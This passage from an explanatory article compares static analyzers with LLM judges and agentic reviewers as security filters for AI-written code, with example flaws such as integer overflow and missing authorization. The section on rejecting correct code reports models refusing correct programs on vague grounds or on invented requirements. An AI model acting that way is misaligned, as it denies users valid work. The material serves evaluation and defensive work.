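                       (order_id,)).fetchone()
    return render_template("order.html", order=row)
```

The query uses a placeholder, which prevents SQL injection. But if dana's order is number 5012, she can change the number in the web address to 5013 and read a stranger's order, because the function never checks that the order belongs to the person requesting it. This flaw is called missing authorization.

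A rule can't flag every database lookup that lacks such a check, because many lookups don't need one. The same code would be correct for the public catalogue page if it queried `products` instead of `orders`. Orders are private, but that is a fact about the shop, not the code. The shop could write its own rule to flag any query on `orders` that doesn't mention the customer. That rule would be useless to most other companies, and it would wrongly flag the page that warehouse staff use to pack everyone's orders.

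Errors in business logic are even harder to detect. If the checkout multiplies price by quantity and accepts a quantity of −3, a customer can order −3 lamps and get a credit. An analyzer treats this as an ordinary multiplication, and a negative quantity might be correct on a returns page.

### 1,080 programs labeled by people

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared CodeQL and Semgrep with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had written the programs for an earlier study, 10 for each of 108 tasks, and each task was prone to one weakness from MITRE's top 25. The comparison used programs that the model had criticized and revised itself, because that prompting method had produced the most secure code in the earlier study.

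One reviewer read all 1,080 programs, and another independently read 108, one from each task. A faculty expert settled the disagreements they couldn't resolve through discussion. The reviewers' agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They found that 39% of the programs were vulnerable.

The published recall and precision allow an estimate of the counts behind them, here rounded to the nearest ten:

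| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Vulnerable, flagged | 140 | 230 |
| Vulnerable, missed | 280 | 190 |
| Safe, flagged | 70 | 210 |
| Safe, passed | 590 | 450 |
| False positive rate | 11% | 32% |

Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, and the reviewers 61%. A study that used only Semgrep would have got the overall rate almost exactly right by luck, because Semgrep's roughly 190 misses and 210 false alarms nearly canceled out. Firouzi and Ghafari report that only 65% of Semgrep's individual verdicts matched the reviewers' labels. A filter has to decide about individual programs, so the matching totals don't show that Semgrep would work well as one.

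CodeQL classified 80% as secure, and Firouzi and Ghafari report that it agreed with the reviewers 61% of the time. Their agreement figures don't match the recall and precision in their table, which imply about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep. That would reverse the order of the two. Agreement isn't very informative here anyway, since a filter that passed everything would have matched the reviewers 61% of the time.

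Programs flagged by either analyzer were more likely than average to be vulnerable. Of the programs CodeQL flagged, 67% were vulnerable, compared with 39% of all programs. A clean report was much less informative. About 32% of the programs that CodeQL passed were vulnerable, as were about 30% of those that Semgrep passed. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same on ordinary code, where 5% of programs were vulnerable, precision would fall to about 14% for CodeQL and 8% for Semgrep.

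The reviewers checked each program only for the weakness its task targeted, so a program labeled "secure" may have other flaws, and 39% is a minimum. Both analyzers often reported weaknesses other than the target, and nobody checked whether those reports were right. The 1,080 programs are also not independent tests, since an analyzer that misses a flaw in one answer to a task will probably miss it in similar answers to the same task.

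One program that both analyzers passed is meant to redirect visitors only to addresses on example.com. It compares the address with a pattern instead of checking the site's name directly, so an address that begins with `example.com@evil.com` may get through. Browsers treat the part before the @ as a user name, so the visitor would end up on evil.com. Recognizing that the check is inadequate requires knowing how web addresses work.

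### Better conditions for CodeQL

CodeQL did much better in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers inspected 40 programs from their experiments with small open models, such as Llama 3.1-8B. CodeQL had flagged half of the programs and passed the other half. The researchers agreed with CodeQL on 37 of them, and its precision was 95% and its recall 90.5%.

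The set-up suited CodeQL because the programs were fairly complete and its rules covered the weaknesses under study. The prompts included the imports, variable definitions and function signatures, and the researchers discarded any program that didn't compile. They used 41 rules, 12 of them written specifically for these scenarios. Researchers who had worked with the rules before had found one false alarm and one miss, and the CodeQL team had fixed both.

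The choice of the 40 programs also raises the recall. In the main tests, CodeQL passed about 70% of the code from the unmodified models, but it passed only 50% of the hand-checked sample, so programs with missed flaws were underrepresented. In 1,000 programs with the original mix, CodeQL would flag 300, and at 95% precision 285 of those would be vulnerable. It would pass the other 700, and if 2 in 20 of those were vulnerable, as in the sample, it would miss 70. Recall would then be 285 out of 355, or 80%. The 2-in-20 estimate is also very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%, which corresponds to a recall from 97% to 56%.

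Sun and colleagues give simplified versions of two of the errors. The false alarm concerns C code that writes a number as text into a space of 100 characters:

```c
char buf[100];
double x = ((double) rand()) / RAND_MAX;
sprintf(buf, "%.2f", x);
```

A number of this type can be more than 300 digits long, which would overflow the space. But `x` is a random number between 0 and 1, so the text is something like 0.84 and always fits. CodeQL flagged the risky operation without considering the range of `x`. In the other example, CodeQL missed a program that requests memory and uses it without checking whether the request succeeded. If the computer has run out of memory, the program may crash.

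### Zero out of 90

CodeQL's worst result comes from *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026), which used COBALT, an analyzer that combines pattern matching with a solver. COBALT first looks for suspicious code, such as a request for memory whose size comes from an unchecked multiplication. It then writes the conditions for a fault as a formula, and the solver searches for values that satisfy it. Any values it finds are an example of an input that triggers the fault.

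Blain and Noiseux's main corpus has 3,500 programs, which seven models wrote in response to 500 prompts. The prompts cover memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling, with 100 prompts for each. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs overall, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The average rate was 87% for integer arithmetic and 25% for cryptography. The solver produced triggering values for 1,055 findings. They left out the strongest models of the time, such as Claude Opus.

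The comparison with other analyzers used an earlier set of 250 programs written by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. COBALT flagged 162 of these, and the solver found triggering values for 90.

| Analyzer | Programs scanned | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | 250 | 16 |
| Bandit | 163 (Python) | 5 |
| Cppcheck | 87 (C) | 0 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 87 (C) | 0 |
| FlawFinder | 87 (C) | 4 |
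| CodeQL 2.25.1 | the 90 with triggering values | 0 |

Semgrep flagged two of the 90, but only because they also used `strcat`, a C function that joins text without checking whether it fits. Blain and Noiseux therefore count 88 of the 90 as missed by every analyzer. They attribute this mainly to one kind of flaw, integer overflow in the calculation of memory sizes, which appears in this line of C:

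```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line requests enough memory for `n` integers of, normally, four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest possible result is 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295, and anything above that starts again from zero, like a car's odometer. The solver's example is n = 2³⁰ + 1, or 1,073,741,825:

n × 4 = 2³² + 4 = 4,294,967,300, which becomes 4

The program receives four bytes, enough for one integer, then tries to store more than a billion integers there. Everything after the first integer lands in memory that may belong to something else. This can crash the program, and an attacker who controls the data may be able to take it over. Checking `n` against a limit before multiplying fixes the bug.

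On a 64-bit computer, the same line does the multiplication in 64 bits. The result fits, so the program requests about 4.3 gigabytes. If `n` is a 32-bit integer, no positive value can cause the overflow there. The example is therefore dangerous on 32-bit systems, such as many embedded devices, but not on a typical modern server.

CodeQL has a rule for exactly this multiplication, so Blain and Noiseux go too far when they call the flaw "structurally undetectable" for analyzers like CodeQL. The rule, described in GitHub's *Overflow in uncontrolled allocation size*, belongs to the extended set of security rules that Blain and Noiseux ran. In GitHub's example, a program reads a number from its environment settings, multiplies it by the size of an item and requests that much memory. The rule flags this unless the program checks the number first.

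But the rule does need the number to come from a user. One of Blain and Noiseux's prompts asks for a C function that reads `n` integers from a file and returns them in newly allocated memory, but it doesn't say where `n` comes from. If the function takes `n` as a parameter, CodeQL has no source, just as it has none when `find_orders` stands alone. Blain and Noiseux acknowledge that CodeQL's overflow rules need a path from a source and treat this as a limit on the flaws it can detect, but the resulting misses are at least as much a consequence of testing isolated functions.

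COBALT's formula instead allows `n` to take any 32-bit value, whatever the rest of the program does. The solver therefore proves that some value of `n` overflows 32-bit arithmetic, not that an attacker can supply it. If every caller sets `n` to 100, the code has a weakness but no vulnerability. Blain and Noiseux also ran test programs for seven selected findings and confirmed six, including four memory errors. The tests used the solver's values directly as inputs, so they don't show that an attacker could trigger the faults in a real application.

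Overflow can't explain all 90 cases either, because 22 are Python programs and Python's ordinary integers grow as large as needed.

Both authors are founders of Cobalt AI, the company behind COBALT, and they used COBALT to select the 90 cases. The set therefore excluded any flaw that only CodeQL could find, and COBALT was certain to get a perfect score. The comparison also doesn't measure how often COBALT is wrong. The published counts imply that Semgrep and Bandit flagged eight programs that COBALT had passed, although according to the text, everything they flagged overlaps with COBALT's patterns.

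The result is still useful to teams that run these analyzers on isolated C functions, because they shouldn't expect alerts about unchecked memory sizes. A fairer test would put each function into two complete programs, one that reads `n` from the network and one that always sets it to 100. CodeQL's rule should flag only the first. COBALT would flag both if its formula still left `n` free.

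## How model judges decide, and what makes their verdicts vary

Unlike an analyzer, a model judge can usually infer from the word "orders" and the surrounding code that a shop's orders are private. But its verdict depends on that inference, which can change with the prompt's wording, with how much of the project the judge receives, and from one run to the next.

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a model judge as a model that receives an item, some criteria and sometimes a reference, such as a correct solution to the same task. It returns a verdict and, optionally, an explanation and suggestions. An output filter normally has no reference, because a team that already had a correct solution wouldn't need an assistant to write one.

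### A single prompt

The simplest design puts the code and the question into one prompt. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o this way to look for cryptographic flaws in Python code from seven other models.

GPT-4o received the code with numbered lines and a list of 58 kinds of flaw. Its instructions were to judge only what the code does and not to assume that missing code is correct. For each flaw it found, GPT-4o had to return the type, a severity, a confidence between 0 and 1, a short reason, and the offending lines copied word for word. The scoring program discarded findings without these lines. The researchers ran the judge several times on each program and took a majority vote.

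The evidence rule should stop some invented flaws, like the log leak that Qwen2.5-72B reported in a program with no logging. But a judge can copy a real line from the program and still be wrong that it is dangerous.

Manolov and colleagues checked 210 programs by hand and report that GPT-4o had a precision of 86.9% and a recall of 85.3%. These figures and the published accuracy are consistent with GPT-4o flagging 93 of 109 vulnerable programs and 14 of 100 safe ones. The counts may be slightly off, because they would give a kappa of 0.71 rather than the published 0.77. If only 5% of programs were vulnerable, precision would drop to about 24%.

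### A small model trained as a classifier

In *GoodVibe*, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to label large amounts of generated code. They chose Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, partly because it takes little compute. They give it a snippet and a fixed instruction to answer 1 if the code is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.

Like any language model, Qwen computes a score for each possible next token (a word or part of one), and here only the scores for "1" and "0" matter. Before any extra training, this judge flagged more than half of the safe code. The researchers then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on code with known labels so that the correct digit would score higher. The false positive rate fell below 16%, averaged over C++ and Java, with a recall of 95%. At a base rate of 5%, about 24% of its alerts would be correct. This is similar to the result for GPT-4o in the cryptography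 audit, although the two judges worked on different code.

The output is a single digit, which is enough to block a completion but doesn't show which line to fix or whether a correct "1" came from the right flaw. A classifier of this kind also depends on its training labels, so there is little reason to expect it to recognize kinds of flaw that the labels rarely cover. Thang and colleagues leave out flaws that only show up across several files.

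### A reviewer that searches the repository

An agentic reviewer works in a loop. The model requests a file or a search, and a program called the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then picks its next step or submits its report.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in this role. Each received a code change, the developer's description of it, and a copy of the repository without its history. Five of the models were prompted to start with the changed functions, follow the code that calls them and the code they call, and check whether the change breaks an assumption made elsewhere. The model had to keep looking after its first finding. The output was a possibly empty list of findings, each with a location, an explanation, a type of flaw, a severity and a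 confidence.

One of their cases shows why the search matters. In Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, a change made a function expect a different kind of table number, but an existing caller still passed the old kind. When the two numbers refer to different tables, Wasmtime accesses the wrong one. The caller isn't part of the change, so a judge that receives only the changed lines can't detect the mismatch.

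Searching takes time and money. Claude Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes and cost about $0.44 per change, while Grok 4.6 took 12.6 minutes and cost about $3.20.

### The shop's code in front of a judge

Most judges shown only `find_orders` would probably flag the joined strings, since SQL injection is among the best-known flaws, but they would be guessing about where `product` comes from. An agentic reviewer can search for calls to `find_orders`, open `search`, and confirm that the product name comes from a web request.

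Having the context doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on ten small JavaScript applications. One application joins a username into a query and passes it to a function named `dbQuery`, which only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. The models could read all of this code, but all 25 runs reported SQL injection. The weakness isn't a vulnerability unless someone connects `dbQuery` to a real database, though a developer might still want to hear about it.

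For `show_order`, the page that displays any order by its number, context can reverse the verdict. A judge that receives only this function will probably guess that orders are private and flag the missing check. But the shop might have the check in another file:

```python
@app.before_request
def check_order_owner():
    order_id = (request.view_args or {}).get("order_id")
    if order_id is not None and not owns(session["customer"], order_id):
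        abort(403)
```

Flask runs this function before it builds any page. If the web address contains an order number and the shop's `owns` function finds that the order belongs to someone else, the visitor gets an error. This check makes `show_order` safe, so the single-prompt judge has raised a false alarm. An agentic reviewer can find the check by searching for `order_id`.

Some checks only look sufficient. Duarte, Oke and Melo (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, give the example of a page that requires a login and then returns an invoice without checking whose it is. The login establishes who the visitor is, not that the invoice is theirs. Or suppose an assistant repairs `show_order` like this:

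```python
row = conn.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer = ?",
                   (order_id, request.args["customer"])).fetchone()
```

The query now includes the customer's name, but takes it from the web address, where dana can type somebody else's. The safe version uses `session["customer"]`, which the shop sets at login. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) likewise argues that, to find authorization flaws, an analysis has to establish whose value the code uses, not only whether the value is tainted.

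Duarte and colleagues have their agents first map each of an application's web addresses to the code behind it, so that the search doesn't depend on where an agent chooses to look. The system found 19 of 30 published access-control flaws, and in 17 of those cases it also didn't flag the repaired version. A second model confirmed 51% of the system's findings. The rest may be false alarms, though the second model can also be wrong.

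### Rejecting correct code

The wording of a prompt can change a judge's verdict on the same code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen asked five models whether correct and buggy programs for more than 700 tasks met their requirements, so the test concerned ordinary bugs, not security. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

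The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. Jin and Chen call this the false negative rate because they treat "correct" as the positive result, but for a filter it is the false positive rate.

| Correct programs rejected | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
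| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

On MBPP, another set of short tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects, but on all three benchmarks, every model rejected more correct code when the prompt also asked for a fix than when it asked for a yes-or-no answer.

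More careful reasoning can't easily explain this, because the prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation and the fix. Simply asking for them seems to have made the models more likely to find fault.

The stricter prompts did let fewer bugs through. With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o accepted 4 of HumanEval's 164 buggy programs and rejected 43 correct ones. With the explanation prompt, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 96 correct ones. Jin and Chen sorted the reasons all five models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show it, and another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task.

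Some of these rejections may be defensible, because a one-sentence requirement can have more than one reasonable reading. The models are also much weaker than today's strongest. The result is still a warning for security filters, which often have the model give a verdict, a reason and a repair at once. A team could ask for the verdict alone, then request a reason and a repair only when the model rejects the code, though Jin and Chen didn't test that.

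### Where suspicion becomes a finding

Many judges also have instructions that limit which flaws they report. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the built-in security review in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 108 flaws in 20 web applications. The review's prompt excluded flaws that let a crafted input make a text search extremely slow. It also told the model to report two other kinds of flaw only at very high confidence. One was the open redirect, where a site forwards visitors to an address that an attacker chose.

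Twenty of the 108 flaws were of these three kinds. Claude Opus 5 found 9 of them with the built-in review and 16 with a general audit prompt. Of 78 other flaws, it found 69 and 71 respectively. So most of the difference on the restricted kinds probably came from the reporting policy, not from what the model could detect. Each figure comes from a single run, and the runs were about a month apart. The study's authors all work for Snyk, which sells a competing analyzer.

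Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the harness. In OpenAI's general coding tool, GPT-5.6-Sol found 148 of 265 flaws and returned empty reports on 41 of the changes. In Codex Security, OpenAI's dedicated security tool, the same model found 126 flaws and returned 72 empty reports. With Anthropic's security harness, Claude Opus 5.5's recall instead rose by 7.7 percentage points, but its reports contained more findings and cost about ten times as much.

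Some teams set a numeric threshold, for example by telling the judge to drop any finding with a confidence below 0.7. They could use the classifier's scores the same way. A confidence that a model writes in its report is harder to interpret, because it is generated text like the rest of the report, and 0.7 from one model may not mean the same as 0.7 from another.

### The same scan, repeated

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. For a one-digit verdict, this matters mainly when the model's scores for the two possible digits are close. In an agentic reviewer, small differences can grow, because opening a different file first can change what the model reads afterwards.

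*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans in which gpt-5-mini looked for flaws similar to ones developers had fixed before. The scans produced 243 distinct findings, of which only 56 appeared in every scan and 55 appeared in just one. Based on the published averages, a single scan found about 134 of them (55%), and three scans combined found about 76%.

Tal, Kloos and colleagues ran each Claude configuration five times on each of their applications and compared the reports with those of Snyk's analyzer. Of the 158 model findings that the analyzer also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that it did not report, 80 appeared in only one run. Some of these 161 may be real flaws that the analyzer missed. The models also differed a lot. Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five findings that the analyzer did not report, and all five appeared in at least two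 runs. Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also found that no model gave consistent results over three repetitions, although Gemini came close.

Teams can combine repeated runs of a judge to reduce false alarms or to catch more vulnerabilities. Suppose a judge flags a vulnerable function in 60% of runs and a safe one in 20%. If a team runs it three times and follows the majority, it will flag the vulnerable function 65% of the time and the safe one 10%. If it acts on any single flag, those rates rise to 94% and 49%. These figures assume that errors are independent across runs, which isn't always true. Voting would not have cleared `dbQuery`, which drew the same false alarm all 25 times.

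Text inside the code, such as comments and names, can also sway a judge, as Yang and colleagues note.

### Flaws from Airbnb's own code

Public benchmarks may be a poor guide to how models perform on a company's own code, which has its own frameworks and typical mistakes. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) therefore tested three models on flaws that people had found and fixed at Airbnb, where both work. The flaws came from outside researchers' bug reports, hired penetration testers and Airbnb's own engineers. The study appeared in November, but the models it tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) were not the strongest available then.

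A confirmed flaw must be in the code just before its fix and gone just after. The authors used this to build two test sets:

- 40 pull requests that had each introduced a flaw. A language model proposed the pull request from the project's history, and one of the authors confirmed it.
- 49 snapshots of a repository from just before a fix. Here a language model checked that it could detect the flaw before the fix and not after.

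The agents used prompts from Airbnb's live review system or close variants, and received no hint about the flaw. They had up to 60 turns to open files, list folders and search for file names. They had no tool for searching inside files, which makes it slow to find every caller of a function. The prompts included an instruction to leave out findings below 0.7 confidence.

GPT-5.5 then compared the findings with the original ticket and judged whether a developer who acted on them would have largely removed the flaw. It could answer yes, no or unknown, and only a yes counted as finding the flaw.

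To try to improve the prompts, GPT-5.5 read the logs and tickets for the missed flaws and suggested changes. The agents then tried the same cases again, so the scores after tuning do not measure performance on new flaws. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Pull requests, before tuning | Pull requests, after | Repositories, before tuning | Repositories, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
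| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (38–67) | 57.5% (42–72) | 61.2% (47–74) | 67.3% (53–79) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20–48) | 30.0% (18–45) | 71.4% (58–82) | 69.4% (56–81) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (9–32) | 17.5% (9–32) | 36.7% (25–51) | 44.9% (32–59) |

GPT-5.5 did best on pull requests and Sonnet 4.6 did best on repositories, but most of the gaps between models could be due to chance. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests is statistically significant. None of the changes from tuning are statistically significant. Each score comes from a single run.

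The scores are also uncertain because GPT-5.5 graded its own findings as well as its competitors', and the study didn't measure whether it favored its own or check its verdicts against people's at scale. On the pull requests before tuning, GPT-5.5 answered "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's reports and one of its own. If all eight had been finds, Sonnet would have scored 20 of 40 instead of 13, and GPT-5.5 would have scored 22 instead of 21.

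The study reports no false positive rate or precision. Extra findings were not counted as errors, because they might be real flaws that nobody had reported.

All three models did better on repositories than on pull requests, but the tasks differed in more than the amount of code. The pull-request prompt told the agent to report only newly introduced flaws and to risk missing a theoretical problem rather than add noise. The repository prompt asked for a full audit, gave worked examples of flaws and listed files to examine, which the paper calls "modified files". If these are the files that the fix later changed, the agents were told where to look, which wouldn't happen in an ordinary scan.

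The logs show how the models failed. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported nothing. These were mostly small changes, such as a new setting or a one-line edit, which can remove an authorization check without looking dangerous. Sonnet 4.6 explored much more, but reported nothing on 74% of the pull requests it missed. Sometimes it found a check on a neighboring function and assumed the code under review had the same protection. In another case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 both read code that let callers bypass authorization. Sonnet called it unconventional coding, while GPT-5.5 found that anyone could perform a privileged operation on another user's behalf.

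On repositories, Sonnet always reported something, even when it missed the target. In one case it missed a leak of private messages but reported eight other problems in the same service, including missing checks on five related pages. The paper describes such findings as real vulnerabilities but doesn't report confirming them. GPT-5.5 tended to move on to neighboring files with no security role. Three times it also opened a file that loaded YAML, a common data format, with an unsafe method that can let an attacker run code, and it reported nothing. Sonnet reliably flagged that method.

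All three models tended to miss errors in business logic, inputs that exhaust a server's resources, known flaws in outside libraries, and untrusted data that passes through many services before it does harm. They also missed cases where a page returned a field that Airbnb treats as internal. Nothing in the code marks such a field as sensitive, so reading the code more carefully wouldn't help.

### Stronger models in autumn 2026

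Yang and colleagues published results for several newer models in October. They used 265 code changes from nine large open-source projects in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each change introduced a flaw that developers later fixed. A model got credit only if Claude Opus 5.5, the scorer, judged that it had explained the cause of the flaw.

| Model | Flaws found | Recall | Empty reports |
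| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 202 | 76.2% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 148 | 55.8% | 41 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 147 | 55.5% | 42 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 53 |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance. The clearest sign of progress comes from comparing GPT-5.6-Sol with GPT-6-Sol, which ran in the same harness with the same settings. The newer model found 58 flaws that the older one missed, and missed only four that the older one found. These recall figures aren't comparable with Airbnb's, since the code, the flaws and the scoring all differ.

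In 68% of the misses, the model had reported a problem in the right file but given the wrong cause. One change to curl, a tool for transferring data, made the program use memory after releasing it. All eight models flagged the file, but four reported that the program had failed to release the memory, nearly the opposite mistake. A developer who investigates such an alert may still find the real flaw, but an assistant that receives it as a repair instruction may fix the wrong thing.

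Flaws in program logic remained harder to detect than memory errors, with an average recall of 52% compared with 73% for memory errors. Recall also fell from 70% for flaws whose cause lay in one file to 39% for flaws whose cause involved five or more.

Yang and colleagues didn't measure false positives either. They ran the models on repaired versions of the same changes, but couldn't determine from their scoring whether a report repeated the flaw that the repair had removed. Grok 4.6 reported only 4% fewer findings on the repaired versions, and GPT-5.6-Sol reported 31% fewer. Most of the remaining findings could be other real flaws or false alarms, and nobody has checked which.

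## Analyzers and judges tested on the same code

Most tests of model judges, including Airbnb's, didn't run an analyzer on the same code, so they can't show which kind of filter works better. The studies that ran both usually found that models catch more flaws. The number of false alarms varies far more from study to study, and so does the quality of the labels used to count them.

### Small models in 2024

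*Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 free analyzers and 12 open models on known flaws in Java, C and Python projects. The models were small even for the time, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). The study left out commercial models such as GPT-4, partly because running them on millions of functions would have cost too much.

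The models judged one function at a time. A flaw counted as found if the filter marked at least one of the functions involved. Zhou and colleagues didn't calculate precision, because a marked function might contain a real but unreported flaw. They reported the share of all functions that each filter marked. This is close to the false positive rate, since fewer than 2 in 1,000 functions had a known flaw.

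The best Java analyzer, Horusec, found 37.5% of the flaws and flagged 1.7% of the functions. A fine-tuned Llama 3 found all of the flaws but flagged 21.8% of the functions. The Java projects averaged about 46,000 functions, so a developer would have to read roughly 800 functions per project with Horusec and 10,000 with Llama.

Without fine-tuning, the models did no better than chance. Asked a plain yes-or-no question, the eight larger models found an average of 59% of the Java flaws but marked 52% of all functions as vulnerable. Marking the same share of functions at random would find at least 52% of the flaws, and probably more, because some flaws involve several functions.

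The study is mainly of historical interest. Its percentages imply that the test data contained only eight Java flaws, nine C flaws and ten Python flaws, so each Java flaw accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the Java result.

### Ten small C# projects

Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, compared GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 with the analyzers SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code. They prepared ten C# projects containing 63 flaws, such as SQL injection, hard-coded secrets and outdated libraries. Each project had only 3,000 to 5,500 characters, so it could fit in one prompt.

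The comparison used F1, which is 2·P·R / (P + R) for precision P and recall R. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two. In a project with 13 flaws, GPT-4.1 reported 15 problems, 11 of them real. Its precision was 11/15, its recall 11/13 and its F1 0.79. SonarQube reported one problem in the same project, and it was real. Its precision was perfect, but its F1 was 0.14 because it missed the other 12 flaws.

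Averaged over the ten projects, F1 was 0.75 to 0.80 for the models. It was 0.26 for SonarQube, 0.39 for CodeQL and 0.55 for Snyk Code. But this average gives a project with one flaw as much weight as a project with 13, and a filter that reports nothing in a project gets a zero. Pooling the published counts from all ten projects gives a smaller gap:

| | Reported | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
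| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 87% | 21% | 0.33 |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 81% | 33% | 0.47 |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 74% | 67% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 74% | 87% | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 79% | 76% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 74% | 83% | 0.78 |

By this count, Snyk Code is not far behind the models.

The set-up also helped the models. Their prompt listed every kind of flaw that the paper says the projects contained, while the analyzers ran with default settings. The models always named the right file but never the right position within it. Gnieciak and Szandala required the right position only from the analyzers. They attribute the models' position errors to the way models split text into tokens. Numbering the lines in the prompt might help, but they didn't test this.

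Reporting the wrong position for a flaw hardly matters in a project this small, because a developer can find the flaw from its description. It matters more if a tool has to attach the warning to a line of a large file. The models also reported some libraries as outdated even though the projects used the latest versions.

GPT-4.1 took 8 seconds per project on average, Snyk Code 21, SonarQube 38 and CodeQL 197. CodeQL took about as long on the smallest project as on the largest, so most of its run time was probably fixed start-up time. These averages are therefore weak evidence about speed on large projects, where a model has much more code to read.

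### Whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 265 known flaws of eight kinds in large C, C++ and Java projects. The researchers first posted the study in January 2026 and later updated it with newer models. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked for the flaws without internet search. For the analyzers, the researchers selected only the rules for those eight kinds of flaw.

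Adding up the published counts gives these totals, with fewer flaws for the analyzers that didn't cover every language or kind:

| | Flaws found | Recall | Warnings | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 192 of 265 | 72% | 626 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 165 of 265 | 62% | 355 | 46% |
| CodeQL | 37 of 265 | 14% | 1,352 | 3% |
| SpotBugs | 23 of 155 | 15% | 950 | 2% |
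| Semgrep | 7 of 215 | 3% | 2,174 | 0.3% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 110 | 0% | 23 | 0% |

The precision figures are probably too low for every filter. Li and colleagues counted a warning in an affected file as false if it didn't match the known flaw, though some of these warnings may have been about other real flaws.

Much of CodeQL's weakness came from missing information about the projects. Fifty of the flaws were memory leaks, where a program reserves memory and never releases it. Large C projects often have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, which CodeQL's standard rules don't cover. When Li and colleagues supplied a list of these functions, CodeQL found 28 of the 50 leaks instead of 3. The list also raised the agents' totals, from 34 to 45 for Codex and from 40 to 48 for Claude Code. To get this improvement, a team has to compile the list for its own project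 and keep it up to date.

In one of the leaks the agents missed without the list, a Linux function reserves memory for a message with `nlmsg_new`, then returns early after an error without releasing it. The file has more than 17,000 lines. Both agents searched it for functions that reserve memory, but neither noticed this one. The flaws that agents missed tended to be in longer files.

The models' training data may also have included some of the 265 flaws, since the flaws and their fixes were public. Li and colleagues therefore ran the filters on 24 current open-source projects or parts of projects as well, 21 of them in versions newer than both models' training data. Nobody knows how many flaws these contain, so the results can show false alarms but not recall.

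Codex raised 44 warnings, of which 9 were false. Claude Code raised 131, of which 103 were false. CodeQL raised 6,874, and about 85% of the 829 that the researchers sampled were false. Most of CodeQL's warnings came from one project, gpac, where 4,827 of them concerned functions that CodeQL treated as possibly returning an empty result. Those functions never do under the project's conventions, so their callers don't need to check.

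Codex also decided which warnings were false, including its own. This could have biased the results in its favor, but people checked 621 of its labels and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five true and five false warnings per filter and project, which should have covered most of Codex's own 44 warnings. Its low number of false alarms is therefore fairly credible, but it may have raised so few because it reported very little.

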